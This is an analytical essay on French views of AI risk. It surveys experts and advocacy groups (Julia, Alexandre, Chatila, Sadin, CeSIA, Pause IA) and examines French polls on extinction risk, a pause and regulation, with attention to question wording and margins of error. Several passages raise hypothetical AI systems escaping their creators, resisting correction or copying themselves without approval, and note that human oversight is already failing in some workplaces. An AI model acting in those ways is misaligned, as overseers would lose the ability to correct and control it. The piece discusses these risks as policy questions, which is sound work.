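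Some scientists are closer to Julia on this question. Laurent Simon, who holds a chair in trustworthy AI at Bordeaux, told Opecst that the "reasoning" of current models resembles a novel in which a fictional character spells out his thoughts. He also said that the method produces better results. For anyone worried about risk, the results matter more, because a program can find a hole in a bank's security whether or not it is really reasoning.

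### Laurent Alexandre: people who cannot keep up

Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon by training and a co-founder of the health website Doctissimo, told a National Assembly fact-finding mission on 7 April 2026 that France must "stop the denial", because AI already surpasses experts at several intellectual tasks, especially programming. Mind Map IA, a website that summarised a clip of the hearing, reports that he criticised Julia by name as too reassuring.

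Alexandre has argued along these lines since *La Guerre des intelligences* (2017), in which he predicted that machines would soon outdo people at intellectual work. He wanted to transform schools first and thought people would eventually have to enhance their brains to stay competitive. In 2025 he published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying") with the essayist Olivier Babeau. In an interview with de Pape (*Laurent Alexandre*), he said that degrees no longer guarantee a good income, that knowledge goes out of date too fast for long courses, and that Europe is becoming irreversibly marginal. He recommended teaching oneself, taking very short courses and learning to direct several AIs at once.

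In Alexandre's account, humanity survives AI, but people lose their usefulness and Europeans lose their independence to whoever owns the machines. He can also be enthusiastic about the technology, and called ChatGPT a tremendous intellectual revolution in a talk published by the Patriots for Europe Foundation (2025), which is linked to the far-right group in the European Parliament. The foundation also published his debate with the philosopher Olivier Rey about what AI will do to civilisation.

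Alexandre's description of the present is better supported than his reputation as a provocateur suggests. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, the deputy head of science at Inria, told Opecst five days before Alexandre's hearing that some senior developers hardly write code any more. He said that in mathematics AI had gone from the level of a student to that of a researcher within a year. Gerbeau was describing his colleagues' work and has no book to sell on the subject. He also cited a report from the US Federal Reserve on how AI was affecting the recruitment of young programmers.

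The forecasts about work and education are weaker. At the same hearing Alexis Bacot, who runs AI projects at the economy ministry, said that 26% of small and medium-sized French firms used AI in 2025. That was 13 points more than a year earlier, but most firms still did not use it. He also cited an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that automation by AI could add 0.7 points to growth for ten years. That would be a large gain, but a much smaller change than the end of the university.

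People who forecast the labour market have a poor record. The deputy Jean-Luc Fugit recalled a 2015 study according to which 60% of the occupations of 2030 did not exist yet. Four years before that date, most people still do jobs that their parents would recognise. Alexandre's best-known prediction, from the early 2010s, is that the first person to live a thousand years may already have been born, which nobody can check within a normal lifetime. An 18-year-old who gives up a degree on Alexandre's advice takes a risk, and Alexandre will not bear the consequences if the advice is wrong.

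### Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers: systems that nobody can supervise

Raja Chatila, a roboticist and professor emeritus at Sorbonne University, worries about systems that companies and public services already use or soon will. He opened the Opecst hearing as a member of the office's scientific council and did not mention extinction. He asked what happens when people use an artificial psychologist, which he thought could harm the vulnerable. He was also concerned about devices that read or influence the brain. These already help patients with Parkinson's disease, but he said combining them with language models raises the question of "intrusion into minds".

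His main argument is that language models learn statistical patterns, so they can mix true and false statements in a way that nobody can untangle, and the consequences can be disastrous. The usual remedy is to have a person check the output and take responsibility for it, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Chatila then asked whether such control would always be possible.

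Gerbeau's evidence suggests that human oversight is already failing in some workplaces. He said that the developers who have stopped writing code no longer have time even to read what the AI writes. People who approve work without reading it are not supervising it, though the law may still hold them responsible. Chatila called research on AI safety very important for this reason, and he warned against forgetting ethical principles and legal obligations, particularly those in the AI Act, as AI spreads. But requiring oversight by law does not make it possible, and he did not say what should happen to a useful system that people cannot check.

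Chatila seems to have signed the pause letter, and his testimony three years later suggests why. His doubts about human supervision apply to the everyday risks raised in the letter as much as to loss of control, so a person could share them and want a slowdown without believing that AI will kill everyone.

Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University who studies emotional interaction between people and machines, has begun to sound more urgent. "Without safeguards, we are heading for major risks," she warned in an interview on the parliamentary channel Public Sénat on 4 December 2026. Jourdin (2026), in *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs*, introduced the programme with three questions: whether AI can escape its creators, whether machines will become more intelligent than humans, and who will hold power in a world that AI dominates. A few years ago, French broadcasters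 would probably have treated the first two as science fiction. "Major risks" is a broad phrase, though, and doesn't show that Devillers predicts extinction. Julia could accept a safeguard against chatbots that manipulate lonely people, but to accept one against a system that resists correction, he would have to believe that such a system is possible.

### Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Éric Sadin: a false prophecy and a real surrender

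Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University who has chaired the CNRS ethics committee, attacked the idea of the singularity in *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017). The singularity is the prediction that machines will improve themselves faster and faster until humans can no longer follow or control what happens. Its advocates relied heavily on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ganascia objected that a past trend may not continue, that exponential growth runs into physical limits, and that a faster computer is not necessarily more intelligent.

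Ganascia also asked who benefits from the story of runaway machines. In his view, the technology companies that warn of them resemble firefighters who start fires, and these companies are meanwhile taking over functions that used to belong to states. He treats extinction as a secondary concern because he thinks the prediction is poorly founded and distracts from a transfer of power that is already happening.

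Ganascia's point about Moore's law was a good one in 2017, but people who expect runaway progress now argue instead that AI can help to build AI. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris research laboratory Kyutai, described the beginnings of this to Opecst. Models now produce training data for other models, grade their answers and are used to train smaller, faster successors. AI researchers themselves use programming agents, which Pérez called "not trivial". None of this amounts to a singularity, since people still choose the goals and pay for the computers, and making a smaller copy of a good model does not make it more intelligent. But the idea of a singularity no longer rests only on extrapolating from progress in chips.

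The philosopher Daniel Andler, a member of Opecst's scientific council, gave a more lasting reason for doubt. LeCun had told the office in 2024 that AI researchers would eventually hit a layer of granite and slow down. Andler replied to colleagues who hoped to break through it that some layers of granite have never given way, either because human intelligence has limits ("we are not gods") or because the effort was not worth it. He may be right about the long run, but progress has not yet slowed where LeCun expected. Pérez told the same hearing that language models had risen from primary-school to university level in some fields within a year.

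The philosopher and essayist Éric Sadin criticises AI on grounds that do not depend on the technology hitting a limit. In *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), he argued that people are giving machines the authority to determine what is true and then to tell them what to do. A navigation app suggests a route, a bank's software decides on a loan, and a warehouse system dictates each movement of a worker's hands. At each step the person has less room to refuse. Since ChatGPT's release, Sadin has extended the argument to language, saying that people who let a machine write for them give up one of the faculties they use to form their own thoughts.

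On 10 February 2025, while heads of state and company directors attended the official AI summit in Paris, Sadin and the journalist Éric Barbier held a counter-summit called "For a humanism of our time" at the Théâtre de la Concorde. It featured speakers whose work AI was changing, such as translators, teachers and journalists, who had little place at the official event.

Sadin treats extinction as secondary because he thinks a society could surrender its judgement while keeping everyone alive and comfortable. Improvements in safety would therefore not satisfy him, and might even make things worse, since people surrender more readily to a machine that is usually right. But his critique is too general. A brain implant that steadies a patient's hand affects human freedom very differently from a program that writes a student's essay, and the patient may well feel more independent with the implant.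 Sadin is most convincing about cases where nobody asked the people concerned, as with the warehouse.

Sadin's position is also closer to the fear of extinction than either side tends to admit. He fears that people will willingly hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Loss of control could begin this way, without machines rebelling.

### CeSIA and Pause IA: extreme risk first

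The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that does research, trains students and lobbies governments, treats catastrophic misuse and loss of control of AI as serious possibilities. In September 2025 it helped launch an international call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and capabilities of AI that all states would forbid. Examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

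In the spring of 2026, CeSIA put a wider programme to the public in an OpinionWay poll. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* lists four measures: international red lines, compulsory independent audits, stricter legal liability for AI providers and compulsory reporting of incidents. Other dangerous industries already face the last three, and none of the four would stop AI development in general.

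CeSIA also criticizes French and European policy. It complains that President Macron promised at the Paris summit that France would "accelerate", while governments made no significant progress on coordinating against the risks. It objects to the Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation supported by France that would delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by nearly two years. It doubts that the European Commission will enforce the law against American companies, given how slowly and weakly the Commission has punished digital platforms.

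These complaints weaken the charge that people who fear extinction neglect present harms. CeSIA wants the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to apply sooner. These systems include software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. In the same text, CeSIA condemns sexual deepfakes, automated fraud and damage to children's mental health, and Chatila could endorse most of what it says there.

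Pause IA, the French branch of the international campaign PauseAI, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until scientists know how to make them safe and the public has democratic control over them. Its members, mostly volunteers, demonstrate and write to members of parliament. CeSIA would let companies continue within set limits and make them stop only at a red line, whereas Pause IA wants them to stop now and resume only once they have shown that it is safe.

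The choice between Pause IA's and CeSIA's proposals depends largely on how well anyone can test an AI system. Gerbeau told Opecst that evaluating the safety of models is still a "very open" subject, and that researchers are "very far" from being able to guarantee how statistical AI will behave. This is a serious problem for CeSIA's programme, because an auditor who does not know what to look for may certify a dangerous model. Pause IA can argue that this is why companies should stop. CeSIA can answer that audits and incident reports will improve the science of testing, and that governments might actually adopt them.

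Pause IA needs a treaty that the United States and China would both sign and let others verify, because a halt in France alone would mainly hurt Mistral while OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors carried on. CeSIA's red lines also need the agreement of both governments, but a ban on letting AI launch missiles, for example, would require a state to give up little that it wants. In the spring, CeSIA hoped that France would use its G7 presidency to start work on the red lines, and it noted that even the Trump administration was considering government approval of models before their release.

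## What do polls show about French fears and wishes for regulation?

CeSIA is a small organisation, but much of the French public expresses similar worries when polled. In September 2026, more than six in ten respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Other polls found less worry or more divided opinion, largely because the pollsters asked different questions.

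### Extinction and a pause

The September figure comes from a poll that the British firm Public First ran in six Western countries for the news organisation Politico, according to Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. In France, the firm questioned 2,094 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Levy (2026), in *IA avancée*, reports that 62.3% of them saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. This included 26.6% who called the risk moderate, 23.5% who called it significant and 12.2% who thought destruction almost certain. Only 6.3% saw no risk, and the remaining 31% or so saw a smaller risk or had no opinion.

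The headline figure depends heavily on the word "moderate", which could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. Levy also mentions no time limit, so people thinking of this decade or the next century could have given the same answer. The two stronger answers still add up to 35.7%, a large share given that Luc Julia considers the scenario a Hollywood fantasy.

The "almost certain" answers are hard to take literally, since people who were almost sure that AI would destroy humanity would probably live differently. Some respondents may have chosen that answer to show how much they dislike AI. Some people also click through online polls without reading, which inflates the rarer answers. But even without the "almost certain" group, half of the sample saw a moderate or significant risk.

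Among respondents, 48.3% wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models and 33.4% wanted to continue for the sake of the benefits. The gap is too large to be a sampling accident, though support for suspension falls just short of a majority. Nearly half (49.2%) thought that insiders were giving their warnings in good faith, while 25.4% agreed with commentators who call the warnings marketing. That view was more common among 25- to 34-year-olds, at 34.2%.

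Public First also asked whether France should accept falling behind in exchange for more responsible and safer AI. Here 42.6% accepted and 40.2% refused. A journalist could easily write that the French put safety before competitiveness, but the lead is only 2.4 points. For two answers to the same question, the usual margin of error on the gap is:

1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

With shares of p₁ = 0.426 and p₂ = 0.402 and n = 2,094 respondents, the result is 0.039, or 3.9 points. The true gap could therefore be anything from 1.5 points in favour of refusing to 6.3 points in favour of accepting, so the poll shows no clear majority view.

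Even this margin is only approximate, because the formula is meant for a random sample of the whole population. Online pollsters usually choose from a panel of volunteers, using quotas to match the population on traits such as age, sex and occupation. The volunteers may still differ from everyone else in ways that neither the quotas nor the formula account for, such as how much time they spend online. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is based on telephone interviews in France, which also reach people who would never join an online panel. But Pew asked about concern and excitement over the use of AI, and about trust in governments to regulate it, so its results can't be used to check the extinction figure.

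### Who wants to slow down?

The widest split in Levy's figures is between men and women. Half of the men (50.3%) refused to let France fall behind, compared with 31% of the women. The sample included roughly a thousand of each, so the 19-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

Support for a pause varied less with politics. Among voters for the left-wing alliance Nouveau Front populaire, 55.8% supported one, compared with 50.6% of voters for President Macron's coalition Ensemble and 48.4% of voters for the far-right Rassemblement national. All three figures are above the national one, so support must have been lower among people who voted for other parties or did not vote. Half of Ensemble's voters want a pause, although Macron promised acceleration.

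Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank favourable to new technology, told journalists that the results fit the usual pattern of a technology panic. He thinks people have become afraid of AI before gaining much experience of it, and that their experience will grow. Many French respondents do have little experience of AI, as 22% never use it and another 14.2% use it less than a few times a month. But only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never use it, and 55.3% of that age group wanted a pause, more than in any other. The sample probably included only about 200 people of that age, which gives a margin of error of about seven points, so support for a pause may not really be highest among the young. Still, their answers don't suggest that using AI has reassured them.

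### Loss of control, threat and opportunity

OpinionWay had already polled the French for CeSIA that spring. CeSIA published the results before a G7 ministerial meeting on 29 May, without giving the interview dates or sample size. Only 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it for a time. Most (62%) said safety, rights and ethics should guide AI above all, while 21% chose performance and innovation. Three-quarters feared losing control of certain AI systems, and 78% worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons. Nearly eight in ten wanted countries to agree on a ban covering any use or capability of AI that endangers people's lives or basic rights.

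CeSIA concluded that accelerated development "puts everyone in agreement... against it". Few people want acceleration, but half of the sample chose neither acceleration nor a strong slowdown. Some may be content with the present pace and others may have no opinion, but CeSIA's article does not give separate figures for these groups.

The 75% who fear losing control of "certain AI systems" are not necessarily afraid of extinction, since the phrase could include a trading program or a driverless car. People also admit to worry easily, because they can worry about a danger they think is unlikely.

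Elabe, another French polling firm, asked 1,503 adults in metropolitan France a more general question on 1 and 2 June 2026, in a poll for the Hauts-de-France region. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, 54% saw AI first as a threat and 45% first as an opportunity. The same formula gives a margin of about five points on that nine-point gap, so the lead for "threat" is probably real. Boursorama used the "threat" finding in its headline, *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois mais reste une "menace"* (2026).

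Many of the people who see a threat use AI themselves. According to Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026), 65% of respondents said they used AI tools, so at least 19% of the sample must both use AI and see it mainly as a threat. Use was higher among people aged 18 to 34 (87%) than among those over 50 (54%), and higher among managers (86%) than among manual workers (56%).

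Reports of Elabe's poll don't specify what respondents thought AI threatened. Only 44% called AI a "real revolution" comparable to the arrival of the internet, and 39% expected a smaller change. People who compare AI to the internet and call it a threat may well be thinking of jobs or false information.

### Are the French more worried than in 2023?

The polling institute Cluster17 surveyed the French about AI for the magazine Le Point in April 2023 and February 2025. Both polls used online questionnaires and quota samples. The first had 2,242 respondents, according to Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), and the second had 1,535, according to the methods note in its *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025).

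It is tempting to line up these polls with Elabe's. The share calling AI a threat would then have more than doubled in 16 months, from 25% in February 2025 to 54% in June 2026. But the three questionnaires offered different answers:

| Poll | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster17, April 2023 | Progress for humanity: 8% | Danger for humanity: 28% | Both: 51%; neither: 6%; don't know: 7% |
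| Cluster17, February 2025 | Progress: 49% | Threat: 25% | Neither: 26% |
| Elabe, June 2026 | First an opportunity: 45% | First a threat: 54% | About 1% |

In 2023 half of the sample answered "both", an option that was not offered in 2025. Its removal alone could explain most of the apparent rise in optimism from 8% to 49%. Elabe gave respondents almost no way to avoid choosing a side, so people who would have answered "neither" to Cluster17 had to pick one. Opinion may have become more pessimistic between 2025 and 2026, but these figures can't show it.

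Cluster17 asked one question on regulation in the same words in April 2023 and February 2025. The share who wanted to regulate AI's development fell from 80% to 74%, the share who wanted to prevent it fell from 8% to 5%, and the share who wanted to leave it free rose from 6% to 14%. The samples were large enough to put that last change well beyond the margin of error. The first poll took place a few weeks after the pause letter and the second just before the Paris summit, when Macron was promoting investment in AI, so the news may have pushed the answers in opposite directions.

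The polling company Ipsos found a similar shift. The share of French people who thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 10 points between 2022 and 2025, according to Ipsos surveys reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The French seem to have become somewhat more relaxed about AI in those years. Neither series reaches the summer of 2026, so the surveys don't show whether the break-in at Hugging Face or the new warnings reversed the trend.

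The Cluster17 polls also found differences between fields that a general question about AI would hide. In 2025, 76% of respondents considered AI an opportunity for medicine and 7% a threat, while for information 16% saw an opportunity and 60% a threat. Views also varied with education. Among people who had left school without the baccalauréat, 37% saw AI in general as a threat, compared with 15% of those with at least five years of higher education. This may be because the first group has less reason to expect AI to make its work more valuable, but the poll did not test this.

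### What would people give up for regulation?

Most people in these polls want rules for AI, but support for strict rules shrinks when the question mentions a drawback. In 2025, three-quarters of respondents to a Cluster17 poll chose regulation, which the pollster had presented as the reasonable middle course between complete freedom and a ban. The same year, between 55% and 73% of respondents in seven EU countries, depending on the country, said effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development, according to YouGov's *European Political Monthly: where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*. France was one of the seven.

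In an Elabe poll reported by Xinhua, 46% wanted strong AI rules even if they slowed innovation, while 43% preferred rules that kept a balance with innovation. That gap is within the margin of error. Quoting only the 46% can make the French sound hostile to regulation, although 89% chose some form of it. In a Public First poll, 42.6% were willing to accept national decline in exchange for regulation.

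Different firms asked these questions at different times, so the falling percentages don't measure exactly how much a stated drawback matters. A spring 2024 survey of 11 countries provides better, though not specifically French, evidence because it varied the circumstances within a single questionnaire. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report that demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the employment scenario changed preferences across the political spectrum.

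French respondents may also have understood "falling behind" in different ways. In a February 2025 Cluster17 poll, only 26% were confident that France could be a leader in new technologies and AI, and 73% thought other sectors deserved investment more. Someone who believes France fell behind long ago would see little to lose in a delay.

### France and other countries

The French resemble Americans more than they resemble their neighbours in their views on extinction. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's September poll, 48% wanted a pause and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. All three figures are within a few points of the French ones. Americans chose "almost certain" more often (17%) and were more divided by party, with 58% of Kamala Harris's voters and 44% of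 Donald Trump's favouring a pause. Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than the French to see a serious risk. The British and Canadians were more willing to make sacrifices, and about 53% of them would accept a delay for safer AI.

In surveys about AI in general, French views resemble those in the rest of western Europe. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, respondents in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative than those in the five western European countries, including France. In another nine-country study, the Mandate survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, between 41% and 45% of respondents in France,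 Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or answered "don't know".

Over 40% of the French have no firm view of AI's merits, yet 62.3% see at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity. A person can be unsure whether AI does more good than harm and still think it might go terribly wrong. The results also suggest that many people had not thought much about extinction before a pollster mentioned it. Opinions formed on the spot depend more on a question's wording, which would help explain why French opinion appears to vary so much between polls.

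The gap between men and women is more stable, with men more positive about AI than women in all nine countries of the Mandate survey. Social Europe suggests that women may be more wary because they suffer most from deepfakes and AI-fuelled harassment. That is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain why Frenchwomen care less about keeping up with other countries.

### Sponsors and timing

The sponsor of a poll usually has more influence over the questions than over the answers. CeSIA, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, sponsored an OpinionWay poll that asked about biological weapons and loss of control. Google, which sells AI, commissioned a Toluna Harris Interactive poll in May 2025 that asked the French about digital technology and the role they expected France and the EU to play in it. Gérard, Reich and Riedler (2025) report in *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l’Intelligence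 Artificielle* that respondents thought digital technology was good for companies and for French society, but were more guarded about AI, particularly if they did not use it. These reservations are more believable because Google had an interest in favourable results.

GZERO Media (2026) states that Public First is not affiliated with Public First Action, an American political group active on AI.

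Timing is a bigger problem for the September poll. Public First began its interviews five days after Coxon's resignation, while Amodei's call for a slowdown was still in the news. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after the same warnings. The French may have reacted similarly, but measuring the effect would require asking them the same question before and after 8 September.

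OpinionWay and Elabe had already found plenty of worry about AI in France in the spring, so the resignation can't have started it. LeCun could still be right that talk of extinction frightens people, because such talk had been in the press since 2023. The September news could also have made the more extreme answers more popular without changing many people's basic attitude.

People who call a risk serious do not necessarily think about it often. In June 2026, GZERO Media reported on a Public First poll, conducted earlier that year, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France. AI development ranked ahead of immigration and energy security, but only just over a third of respondents listed it among their top concerns for the next five years.
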